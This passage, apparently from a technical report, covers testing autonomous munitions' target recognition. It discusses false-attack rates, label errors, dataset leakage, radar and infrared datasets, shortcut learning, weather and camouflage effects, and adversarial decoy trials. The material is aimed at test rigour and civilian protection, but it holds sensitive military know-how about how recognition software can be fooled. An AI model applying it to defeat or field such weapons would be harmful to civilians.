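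In *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, Rosario (2007) plots the best achievable chance of attacking the target against the highest permitted chance of a false attack. This curve accounts for the number of false targets in the area, so it is more useful to a planner than the software's operating curve, but it has to be redrawn for each area.

### Scatter, density and repeated errors

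Jacques compared the formulas with computer simulations and found that the results differed by no more than about 6 per cent. But the simulations also scattered false targets at random and used the same kind of confusion matrix, so the agreement mainly confirms the algebra.

Real trucks gather on roads and in villages, so the density of false targets varies from area to area. Suppose nine out of ten search areas contain no false targets and the tenth has ten per square kilometre. The average density is one per square kilometre, for which the formula predicts a false attack on 25 per cent of missions. The true rate across all the areas is only 8 per cent, because most missions encounter no false targets, but in the tenth area it is 84 per cent. Using an average density can therefore overstate the danger for the programme as a whole while badly understating it for people in the tenth area.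 The formula also assumes that the launcher's position is unrelated to the trucks' positions, so the launcher's crew can make matters worse by parking in the tenth area.

The density is hard to know. Kish and colleagues say that planners can obtain all the parameters from the sensor's specification and intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, and Rosario also describes the necessary intelligence as readily available. An order of battle lists military units and their equipment, so it may help with estimating decoys and wrecks, but not the number of milk tankers that use a road on a weekday morning. Jacques is more cautious and recommends repeating the calculation with a range of densities and false report probabilities. For a civilian area, that range should cover market days and harvest time as well as a quiet night.

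The formulas also treat each encounter as independent of the others. This is often tolerable for one munition making one pass, but it fails when planners send several munitions over the same ground or use a second look to confirm the first.

In theory, a second scan can greatly improve precision. In an invented example from Cazares, a cargo scanner flags 590 items, of which 90 contain a threat. A more expensive scanner then examines the flagged items and clears all but 108, of which 88 contain a threat, so precision rises from 15 to 81 per cent. The higher base rate helps the second scanner, because threats make up 15 per cent of the items it examines and only 1 per cent of those the first examined. But it still has to clear 480 of the 500 harmless items that the first scanner flagged, and it can do that only if its false alarms have different causes.

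Two munitions of the same design are likely to make the same mistakes. In Jacques's example with three kinds of non-target, the software misidentifies 10 per cent of objects on average. If one munition misidentifies an object, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5 per cent, because the object probably belongs to one of the more confusing kinds. Both will therefore misidentify about 1.45 per cent of objects, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The 1.45 per cent figure is too low for two munitions approaching along the same path, because both will view the object from the same side. Approaching from different directions would reduce these shared errors.

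Requiring confirmation also means missing some real targets, since both munitions have to recognise them. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) found in simulations that munitions that confirmed each other's targets killed fewer of them when the false target attack rate was below about 0.005 per square kilometre, but did better than the alternatives as the rate rose. Jacques found a similar pattern. At a rate of 0.05, with a warhead that kills half the time, confirmation raised the chance of success from 0.14 to 0.38. At 0.005, with a more lethal warhead, it lowered the chance slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70. These comparisons count destroyed targets, so a commander who is also worried about civilian vehicles might accept the small loss even in the desert.

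### Separate figures for each kind of object

The separate columns that Jacques recommends for different kinds of non-target also need separate densities. The false target attack rate is then a sum, with one term for each kind:

a = d₁F₁ + d₂F₂ + d₃F₃ + …

Suppose testers show the software 980 farm trucks and 20 fuel tankers, and it misidentifies 2 of the trucks and 8 of the tankers. The pooled false report probability is 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent, the same as in the earlier table. Calculated separately, the probability is 0.2 per cent for farm trucks and 40 per cent for tankers.

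If the munition then searches an area with one false target per square kilometre, half of them tankers, the pooled figure predicts a 0.25 chance of a false attack. With separate figures, the false-attack rate is about 0.2 per square kilometre and the chance of a false attack is 0.92. The estimated chance of attacking the launcher falls from 0.63 to 0.08. The software and the total number of objects have not changed, and the pooled figure summarised the test accurately.

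Huang and colleagues found the same effect in their financial data. Across all three sets of dates combined, 59 per cent of the detections were false, but this did not match the rate in any individual set.

How finely to divide the objects is a matter of judgement. A column for "civilian trucks" would still combine the farm trucks with the tankers, but separate columns for every model of tanker would leave only a few examples in each, and even 8 errors out of 20 give wide confidence bounds. Testers could sensibly start by separating objects that look different to the sensor, then those whose destruction would do different kinds of harm. A tanker and a school bus may have equal false report probabilities, but few commanders would accept the same limit for both. Rosario mentions that a false target could be a hospital, and a pooled rate counts an attack on a hospital the same as an attack on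 a wreck.

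## Gathering test imagery with reliable labels

To measure separate error rates for farm trucks and fuel tankers, testers need images of both and must know which vehicle is which. They can place the vehicles themselves and match position records to the images, ask analysts to label vehicles the testers did not place, or inspect what a weapon has hit.

### Vehicles placed on a range

Testers who park a vehicle themselves know what it is, but they can still be wrong about its exact position or condition. In August 2008 an aircraft with an imaging radar flew 31 circles around an area five kilometres across. *Wide Angle SAR Data for Target Discrimination Research* (Dungan, Ash and colleagues) describes the data released from that experiment, which cover 33 civilian vehicles. Satellite positioning located objects to within one or two metres, and the team knew the height of the ground under each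 vehicle to about a metre. Position errors of that size are acceptable for a launcher alone in a field, but they could swap the labels of two cars parked side by side.

During the flights, the team turned some vehicles, removed others and opened doors, noting the orbit on which each change happened. They also draped a mat over one car, but it fell off at an unknown time, so the labels on later images of that car are correct about its model but unreliable about whether it was covered.

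Even a small open hatch changes a radar image, because the waves are only about three centimetres long. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* reports that matching computer models to vehicles from MSTAR, the radar collection of the 1990s, took a long time because the position of each hatch and door had to be worked out from old photographs and programme reports. Photographing every vehicle before each pass would have taken much less time.

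The same article calls collecting and labelling data "prohibitively expensive" and suggests that MSTAR had gone more than 20 years without a replacement because of the cost of flying a radar. Vehicles add to the cost, since missile launchers can't be rented like most of the cars Dungan and colleagues used.

### Matching position logs to images

Each vehicle's logged position has to be converted into a position in the image. In *FieldSAFE* (2017), a dataset for farm machinery, the team did this by surveying ground markers with precise satellite positioning, locating them in video from a hovering drone, and using the pairs to calculate which pixel corresponded to which coordinate. For moving vehicles, the camera and logger clocks must also be synchronised. If a truck is travelling at 15 metres per second and its logger is one second out, the label will be 15 metres from the truck.

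To label vehicles in *ATRNet-STAR*, a Chinese radar dataset, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) combined records of where they had placed the vehicles with ordinary photographs of the scene. They report that some vehicles were too well hidden to label. For *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning Embedded in Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (2025), researchers matched cars in drone images to ground-level video, where a commercial service could recognise the model, and blacked out any car the service could not identify.

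Both choices are reasonable for general research, but in a weapon test they would remove the objects the software is most likely to get wrong. Testers should keep those objects, label them "unknown" and report how many there are.

### Analysts' labels and inspection after a strike

Analysts have no position logs for enemy vehicles or passing traffic, so they have to label those vehicles by eye. For the aerial photographs in *cofga* (2021), two independent teams searched each image and drew boxes around the vehicles. Experts then added finer labels and corrected mistakes, and other experts checked the result. This process mainly takes skilled people's time, since several of them look at every vehicle.

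Datasets often report how closely annotators agree. The drone dataset with the blacked-out cars has an average consistency score of 0.9768, which its makers call exceptionally high. But a disagreement rate of around 2 per cent would still be 20 times a false report probability of 0.1 per cent. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. For example, two analysts looking at the same blurred image may both mistake a launcher under netting for a truck. Labels from another source can help, but they contain errors too. Liu and colleagues describe label noise as a significant problem in radar datasets of ships, which are labelled using ship-tracking records.

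Inspectors who reach a wreck can often identify it better than any analyst could from the air. But they may arrive too late or find too little left, and they can't reach enemy-held ground. They also see only what the weapon attacked, so their findings can give its precision but not its false report probability. Even the precision is doubtful if they reach only 20 of 30 attacked objects, because the other 10 may differ from those 20.

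### The two main radar datasets

Most public research on radar target recognition uses the MSTAR dataset, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ATRNet-STAR, from China's National University of Defense Technology, is meant to replace it.

| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1995 and 1996, in Alabama and Florida | 2023 to 2024, in China |
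| Vehicles | 10 types, mostly military | 40 types, all civilian |
| Surroundings | Grass | City, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil |
| Resolution | 30 cm | 12 to 15 cm |
| Vehicle images | 14,557 | 97,375, each supplied in two formats |

MSTAR's public images show only 22 individual vehicles, according to *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross. Eleven are T-72 tanks and three are BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles. For each of the other eight types, every image shows the same vehicle.

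This is a serious limitation for anyone measuring misidentification. Wise and colleagues treat two of the vehicles, a ZIL-131 truck and a bulldozer, as non-targets. Rejecting all 573 images of the truck would show only that the software could reject that one truck on grass. The dataset also has about 1,160 image patches of clutter, but the most relevant category combines small buildings and vehicles.

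ATRNet-STAR has far more variety and took nearly two years to make. Its makers count 194,324 images, but *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) points out that this total includes each image twice, once with distances as the radar measured them and once projected onto the ground. The manual, *高地·慧眼 ATRNet数据集 STAR 1.0 使用说明* (2025), lists 97,375 images in one format and 96,949 in the other.

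Even these 97,375 images show only about 24,000 distinct views in each format, because the radar recorded four polarisations (combinations of the directions in which the transmitted and received waves vibrate) and the dataset stores each as its own image. The manual lists 24,361 images in one polarisation and 73,014 in the other three combined.

The five scenes also cover a limited range of conditions. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in the woodland and on the bare soil. The team flew mostly at night in dry weather with light wind, and kept the vehicles a set distance apart, so the images show no crowded car parks.

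ATRNet-STAR has no military vehicles, so a developer might combine its civilian trucks with MSTAR's tanks. The software could then score very well by recognizing which radar took each image, without learning anything about trucks or tanks.

### Infrared, drone and satellite images

The main public infrared set with military labels comes from the US Army's night vision laboratory. DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, distributes the set, which contains 185 gigabytes of infrared and visible images of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles at various ranges and angles. The images come with ground truth, weather records and the temperature difference between target and background. The Air Force's Eglin Signature Data Center has a larger collection that includes vehicles with hot and cold engines. Much of it is classified, and contractors need a government sponsor to get any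 of it, as Knight (2020) explains in *Infrared Imagery Datasets*. The Army used commercial cameras, as Eglin mostly did, so a tester still has to show that a weapon's own sensor would produce similar images.

Many other infrared datasets exist, but few are suitable. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists 32, mostly with broad labels such as "drones", "ships" and "vehicles". Images labeled only "vehicle" can't be used to test whether software mistakes a bus for a launcher.

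Military drone images are scarcer. KIIT-MiTA, a public set, has 1,700 images and about 4,100 labels, with classes that include artillery, according to *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026). A European consortium made a better documented set, STORE, but does not share it. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, used 3,316 frames from 80 STORE videos, showing T-72s, BMP-1s and other military vehicles along with civilian cars and vans. All the aerial videos came from a site in France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so a difference in score between the two could be due to the viewpoint, the site or the snow. The researchers merged military and civilian vehicles into one class because they were testing models built on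 civilian data, so their scores do not measure misidentification as a weapon tester would define it.

Satellite datasets are large but general. xView, for example, has over a million labelled objects in 60 categories such as vehicles, buildings and boats. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) lists only one dataset under its military heading, which is for writing captions and uses images from drones and ground robots. Liu and colleagues explain that most satellite radar images are too coarse for recognising vehicles in complex scenes, and that researchers can't control or easily identify vehicles whose owners aren't taking part.

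### Why military images are scarce

A country seldom has more than a few examples of an enemy's newest equipment, and it may not want to reveal which ones it has or how they look to its sensors. *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR* (Balleri, Aouf and colleagues, 2019) describes radar images of model military vehicles, and the university that hosts the files has permanently embargoed even these.

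Images also go out of date, because a crew can add armour, fuel drums or a metal cage to a vehicle in an afternoon. MSTAR includes T-72s with fuel drums and reactive armour, but only as they were in the 1990s.

For a study of misidentification, the biggest gap in existing imagery is in what surrounds the targets. Range staff usually park intact vehicles in the open, with no burnt-out wrecks, camouflaged trucks or civilian cars passing a column of tanks. Combat footage, including footage from Ukraine, shows more of these things, but usually without reliable records of what each object was. Testers can fill part of the gap cheaply by photographing ordinary traffic with the weapon's sensor, since civilian vehicles aren't secret.

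### How label errors limit the result

Suppose the software's actual false report probability is 0.1 per cent and it correctly declares 95 per cent of launchers. Testers show it 10,000 objects labelled as trucks, but 100 of them, or 1 per cent, are really launchers.

The software misidentifies about 10 of the 9,900 real trucks. It also correctly declares 95 of the 100 mislabelled launchers, and the testers count each of those as a mistake. They record 105 false reports and a rate of 1.05 per cent, about ten times the true one. If m is the share of "trucks" that are really launchers, and C and F are again the correct and false report probabilities, then:

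measured rate = (1 − m)F + mC

Testers can rearrange this to find F if they know m very precisely. With a measured rate of 1.05 per cent, an m of 0.9 per cent gives an F of about 0.2 per cent, while an m of 1.1 per cent gives almost zero. For bad labels to contribute less than a tenth of the true rate, no more than about 1 in 10,000 of the "trucks" could be a launcher.

A cheaper remedy is to re-examine the 105 disputed objects using better evidence, such as range logs or ground photographs. This would remove most of the false reports caused by bad labels, but would miss cases where the analyst and the software made the same mistake. If both mistook the same 10 trucks for launchers, the testers would record 10 correct reports and no misidentifications. The testers should therefore also recheck a random sample of objects on which the label and software agreed, especially those labelled as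 launchers.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the software during development. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) warns that putting very similar images in the development and test sets can cause leakage, just as putting the same file in both does. Consecutive video frames are one example. STORE averages about 41 frames per video, so a random split of the frames would put frames from nearly every video in both sets.

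The usual MSTAR test has this problem. Developers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that both sets show the same vehicles in the same places, from nearly the same directions. The software can therefore match a vehicle to its label by recognising the ground around it. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in both sets, a network still identified the correct type about 73 per cent of the time.

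ATRNet-STAR's standard split randomly assigns 70 per cent of images to training and 30 per cent to testing. Shaya describes images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions as near-duplicates, which a random split would put in both sets. Polarisation increases the overlap because each test image has three matching images in other polarisations, showing the same vehicle at the same moment. The chance that at least one of those three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent.

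### Splitting by vehicle, site and date

To prevent this, testers should record which individual vehicle, site and day each image shows when they collect it, then assign whole groups of images to training or testing. All images of one launcher go in the same set, as do all frames of one video. Images of the same civilian truck should also stay together, because software can memorise civilian vehicles too.

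A strict split uses up data quickly. Suppose a programme photographs six launchers at each of three sites and reserves two launchers and one site for the test. Of the 18 combinations of launcher and site, 8 are available for training and only 2 pair a new launcher with a new site. The other 8 pair a new launcher with a familiar site, or a familiar launcher with a new site. They can't be used for the headline score, but they help testers find out whether new launchers or new sites cause more errors.

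Dates need the same care, since images taken on one day share weather, ground moisture and sensor calibration. If the team visits each site only once, it can't separate the effect of the site from that of the day. Two short visits in different seasons would be more useful than one long visit.

Existing datasets allow only some of these splits. ATRNet-STAR has an official split by scene, which uses sandstone and bare soil for training and the other three scenes for testing, but the same vehicle types appear in both sets. Eight of the types in MSTAR have only one vehicle each, so they can't be split by individual vehicle. MSTAR does have several T-72s, and Wise and colleagues recommend training on images of one and testing on others.

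### Keeping a sealed test set

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) criticises MSTAR because everyone knows the training and test images in advance, which makes the evaluation unrealistic. The original programme ran regular independent evaluations for three years, according to *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (1999).

A programme can give developers one set of images for practice and have an independent group collect and hold another for testing. The group should return overall scores without the images, log every run, and retire the set after a limited number of runs. It also needs to check the files for clues to the correct labels. MSTAR stores the ground truth in each image file's header, and the test package that Wise and colleagues describe removes it before the software sees the image. The location and time remain, so developers are instructed not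 to use them.

Software built on a publicly available model raises another difficulty, because the model's makers may have trained it on any image they could find online. Because access to STORE is restricted, Liezenga and colleagues could guarantee that no public model had been trained on it. Keeping a test set secret does not make it representative, however. If the independent group photographs only parked trucks on a dry range, the score will apply only to such scenes.

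## Testing under new scenes, weather, viewing angles and decoys

To learn a target recognition system's error rate beyond a single range, testers have to vary the operating conditions, which are the states of the sensor, the target and the surroundings. Liu and colleagues planned ATRNet-STAR around these three groups, which they took from earlier discussions of MSTAR. For the launcher-hunting munition, the list might begin like this:

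| Group | Conditions to vary |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Individual unit, distance, viewing angle, dirt on the window |
| Target | Model, position of moving parts, damage, added equipment, camouflage |
| Surroundings | Type of scene, season, weather, time of day, nearby objects, decoys, jamming |

The conditions in the target row apply to civilian objects too. If testers put nets only over launchers, they learn how many launchers the software misses, but not how often it mistakes a farm truck under a tarpaulin for a launcher.

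### Choosing combinations

Even a short list of test conditions produces many combinations. Three scenes, three kinds of weather, three kinds of covering, four viewing angles, and day or night make 216. With 50 false targets in each, the test would need 10,800 encounters.

Changing one condition at a time from a clear day in the desert would miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. Software might cope with rain and with darkness, for example, but not with rain at night. A designed experiment uses a small set of combinations chosen to reveal as much as possible. In this example, 12 are enough for every pair of settings to occur together at least once. Testers can then compare the average error in rain with the average in clear weather, because each includes a similar mix of the other conditions. Twelve combinations can't cover every group of three settings, so testers should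 add any that they expect to be common or dangerous in use. Testers can't schedule fog, so they may have to keep a site and crew waiting for it.

An Air Force test described in 2021 shows why the choice of combinations matters. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson recalled an experimental program that had learned to find one surface-to-surface missile at a time from a sensor's slanting view. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

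The 90 per cent in the headline was the software's confidence in its answers, not a measured success rate. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together in what Defense One calls a "subtle tweak", so the result can't show which change caused the failure. Testers would need all eight combinations of old and new settings to separate the effects, or four if they assumed that the effects simply add together.

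### Error by condition and on average

Testers should report the false report probability for each condition, along with an average weighted by expected use. In this invented example, false targets are nine times as dense in towns as in open country:

| Condition | False report probability | Share of area searched | Share of false targets encountered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country by day | 0.3% | 60% | 33% |
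| Open country at night | 0.6% | 30% | 17% |
| Town | 6% | 10% | 50% |

The average false report probability is just under 1 per cent when weighted by area, and 3.2 per cent when weighted by the false targets that the munition will encounter. The second figure is the right one because the probability applies to objects rather than to area.

The weights are forecasts, and the weapon's users are better placed to make them than its developers. A National Academies study of AI testing for the US Air Force similarly concluded that users have as much say as developers in how much testing is enough. If the war moves into towns, the average will be out of date, but the separate figures can be reweighted.

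Commanders may also set different error limits for different places. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson relays an argument that the military could accept more errors in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave than in a city. An error rate averaged over both places would not show whether a weapon met either limit.

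### Shortcuts in the background

A neural network learns whatever features separate the classes in its training images, and these may be in the background. If every launcher stood on gravel and every truck on grass, the network could score perfectly by recognising gravel. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A test at the same site would not reveal it, but the network might later mistake a truck on gravel for a launcher.

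Two controls can expose a shortcut. In a background-only control, testers blank out the vehicle and see how often the software still gives the right answer. In a target-only control, they blank out everything else. Shaya ran both on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, training a fresh network for each kind of image and averaging three runs. The table gives the percentage of vehicles identified correctly:

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
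|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

For the 73.3 per cent result on MSTAR, the network received only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge of each image. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are not centred, so the position of the blank square could have revealed the answer. Shaya tested this by giving a network only the square's position, and it scored 5.2 per cent.

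These figures measure how much information the background contains, but not how much a normally trained network relies on it, because the background-only network was trained on images without vehicles. An earlier MSTAR experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tested this reliance by altering only the test images. Removing the background cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, and hiding the vehicle cut it to 27 per cent. The blanking itself may have caused some of both losses, because the classifier had never seen images with parts blanked out.

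### New scenes

The last row of the table uses ATRNet-STAR's official split by scene. The network correctly identified 96.8 per cent of images held back from the two simple training scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in the three more cluttered test scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised this to 30.8 per cent, with gains in all three scenes, so the background was causing some of the errors. In the training scenes, the network could correctly identify 75.6 per cent of images from the background alone.

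The background accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the familiar and new scenes, and hiding the background recovered 8 of those points. Even the "vehicle only" images included some ground, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was 45. The surroundings also change how the vehicle itself appears in radar images. Liu and colleagues describe buildings and roadside trees whose shadows hide parts of vehicles, and woodland trees whose echoes overlap those of the vehicles.

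Pretraining on more radar images didn't solve this. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks). It had been pretrained on about 180,000 radar images but identified only 16.8 per cent of vehicles in the new scenes. When the vehicle was blanked out in familiar scenes, it scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the other network, so it had learned more from the background. It may not be worse than the other network in new scenes, because the dataset's official results put it slightly ahead, at 19.5 per cent to 16.5. The best official result for networks using this kind of image was 33.6 per cent.

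None of these percentages can be converted into a false report probability, because the test was closed-set. Every image contained one of the 40 known vehicle types, never just empty ground or an unfamiliar object, and the network had to choose among those types. Mistaking one civilian car for another counted as an error, although a weapon might correctly ignore both. The training data were also relatively limited, with at most 800 images per type in the familiar-scene experiments and a scene-change training set a quarter of the size of the test set. Shaya used one main type of network and only the strength of the radar echoes, not their phase. A programme with more varied training images could well do better, but its developers would have to show this in scenes they had not used.

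According to Shaya, the two controls require two extra training runs for each setting. Government testers often can't retrain a contractor's software, but they can run a similar check on the range by swapping the positions of the trucks and launchers. If the errors stay at the same positions after the swap, the software is using the ground to identify the vehicles.

### Viewing angles and distance

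A radar's depression angle is how steeply it points down. Shaya trained networks on 14 sets of angles chosen from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, then tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Every network had 230 training images per vehicle type, regardless of how many angles were in its set.

Networks trained at one angle identified 83 to 89 per cent of vehicles at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57 per cent. It fell to 39 per cent at a gap of 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Given these results, the Air Force's move from an oblique to a nearly vertical view looks like a severe test.

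The average for a gap of 15 degrees covers accuracies from 37 to 73 per cent, and steep views were the hardest. Training at more angles didn't help. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45, and splitting its training images between 30 and 60 degrees raised this only to 71.3. Splitting them between 15 and 30 degrees lowered it to 63.9. The total number of training images was fixed, so collecting plenty at every angle might still work. The experiment didn't test gaps smaller than 15 degrees, because the dataset has no angles in between.

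The viewing angle from an aircraft is known, so Shaya proposes passing an image to an analyst when the nearest reference images are from a very different angle. An autonomous munition has no analyst, but its designers could stop it from attacking at untested angles. The software's confidence is a poor substitute for such a rule, because when a vehicle type had no reference images at the current angle, the software usually identified it as another type that did.

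Distance causes similar problems for infrared sensors. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports that its thermal recognition software was up to 99.6 per cent accurate at distances of up to 5,000 metres. It treats testing at distances unlike those in the training data as harder, and says most studies don't attempt it.

### Night, fog, rain and snow

Some of the most recent measurements of the effect of weather come from road cameras. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them on real images of bad weather and darkness. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which combines precision and the share of objects found.

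| Condition | Test images | Loss compared with the clear-day score |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0 to 3% |
| Snow | 496 | 16 to 24% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19 to 35% |
| Night | 487 | 50 to 63% |

Results for individual classes were more uneven. At night the score for cars fell by 22 to 34 per cent and the score for buses by 77 to 88 per cent. Results for trucks were about as bad as those for buses, but the night images contained only 22 trucks.

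Mahin and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that the environment alone caused the losses. The clear images came from one dataset and the others from another, so the cameras and roads changed along with the weather. A better comparison would use footage of the same streets in both conditions.

A single score also doesn't show whether a detector is making more false detections, the error that matters most here. Faster R-CNN and YOLO11m lost similar shares of their car scores at night, 25 and 22 per cent. The published precision figures and object counts imply that Faster R-CNN's false car detections rose from about 9.6 to 12.8 per image, while YOLO11m's fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. YOLO11m's score dropped mostly because it missed more cars. Mahin and colleagues rank Faster R-CNN as the most robust of the five detectors because it kept the largest share of its clear-day score, but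 a weapon tester would worry more about its false detections.

The fog result may not hold for a sensor high above the ground. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) reports that dense fog blurs targets in drone images until background structures resemble them, which leads to false detections. Developers can try to clean up the images first, but *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better. Either change calls for another test in clear weather, where it may have made the software worse.

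There are fewer public figures for military systems. The best known concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later expanded to satellite images. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's figure could drop to 30 per cent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the system was searching for a new type of object.

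Manson later told The Wire China that scores for algorithms that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, then recovered after the military collected new images and had vendors retrain the algorithms. None of these reports gives the number of images or the scoring method. The tank figures also show only how often Maven recognised a real tank, not how often it mistook something else for one.

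### Partly hidden and camouflaged vehicles

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested how well versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the internet, could identify 18 types of military vehicle when part of the image was hidden. They covered photographs with grey patterns, from nothing to the whole image in steps of 5 per cent. Scattered marks imitating rain or snow reduced accuracy much more than solid blocks did. At about 80 per cent coverage, one version lost 22 points of accuracy behind vertical bars and 60 points in simulated rain. A solid block leaves some parts of the vehicle intact, such as a turret or a set of wheels, while scattered marks break up every part.

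They also trained the final layer of one version on a few images of each vehicle. Accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent, but robustness to snow fell from 54 to 36 per cent. The robustness score is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage divided by the accuracy on clear images, so it fell because accuracy on clear images rose. Multiplying the score by the accuracy on clear images gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before training and 32 per cent after. A tester with only clear images would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of training in snow.

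Grey dots are a crude imitation of snow. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize radar studies that imitate obstructions by setting part of the image to zero, which doesn't look like the real obstructions in their data.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested detectors on 303 photographs of vehicles under real foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers. Detectors trained on uncovered vehicles did substantially worse on these pictures. Adding artificial camouflage to the training images raised the detection score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by at most 4.4 for multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor.

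Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were easy to find and the hard part was telling similar types apart. A munition viewing them from above at a distance of a kilometre might not detect them at all. The camouflaged vehicles were all military. Software trained to find launchers under nets may misidentify covered haystacks and trucks as launchers, and only a test that includes covered civilian objects would reveal this.

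### Decoys and an opponent who adapts

Decoys are already common on test ranges, sometimes as stand-ins for real targets. In late 2020, soldiers and Marines in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at a base in North Carolina, then passed the data to a missile system, according to C4ISRNET. Finding the inflatable was a success because it represented a real tank, but in a test against decoys, identifying it as a tank would be an error. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand what each inflatable represents. If they use the same kind as a target in one trial and a decoy in the next, they will score contradictory answers as correct.

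Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adaptive adversaries but doesn't explain how to run them. One reasonable method is to have a team with no stake in the weapon's success play the adversary. The team should know about as much as an enemy could learn, such as which decoys the weapon attacked last time, and be free to change its decoys and their positions between rounds. The weapon's software stays the same throughout. If the weapon attacks 2 of 20 decoys in the first round, 6 in the second and 10 in the third, testers should report all three results, because the average of 6 would hide the fact that the team was still finding better decoys when the test ended.

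Test runs with decoys also have to include real launchers. Otherwise, developers could pass by raising the threshold until the software identified almost nothing as a target. The decoys have to be convincing to the weapon's own sensor at the distance where the weapon makes its decision, because an object that looks like a launcher on camera may look nothing like one on radar.

An attack on a decoy always wastes a munition, but it may or may not endanger civilians. Testers should score these effects separately. Suppose they compare two versions of the software using 40 decoys, half in empty fields and half beside houses:

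| | Attacks on decoys in fields | Attacks on decoys beside houses | Munitions wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 11 |
| Version B | 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 9 |

Version B wastes fewer munitions but makes six times as many attacks beside houses. A commander who saw only the totals would choose Version B, even though it is more likely to kill civilians. An enemy who noticed its weakness could put more decoys in villages.

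Wrecks can draw attacks even when no one placed them as decoys. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine couldn't at first distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Each successful attack may leave another wreck, so a test range with only intact vehicles represents, at best, conditions at the start of a war.

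## Using synthetic imagery and simulation as evidence

Range staff can rarely provide burnt-out tanks, fog when a test needs it, or an enemy's newest launcher, but a computer can generate images of all three. A full simulation can also model the munition's flight as it searches for targets, with the weapon's own software processing the synthetic images.

Weapons programmes use synthetic imagery for different purposes, which need different amounts of proof. Developers use it to train the software, and if the images are poor, an ordinary test on measured images will show it. Testers use it to look for failures, for example by rotating a simulated fuel truck under netting until the software misidentifies it as a launcher. They can then park a real truck at the same angle to check whether the software makes the same mistake.

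The third purpose, estimating an error rate, needs the strongest proof. If the software misidentifies 60 of 1,000 simulated trucks, a tester might report a false report probability of 6 per cent. A mistake in that figure could go unnoticed, because the simulation has replaced the trials that would have exposed it. The figure is accurate only if the software misidentifies simulated trucks as often as real ones and the simulation contains the right mix of trucks and conditions.

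Synthetic training images don't need to match the mix of scenes a weapon will encounter. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, cites several studies in which more variety in synthetic images helped training more than greater realism did. A developer can therefore train on images of purple trucks under green skies if that helps, but an error rate measured on those images would be useless for estimating how often the weapon misidentifies real targets. The review also found far less research on using synthetic images for testing than for training.

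### How computers make the images

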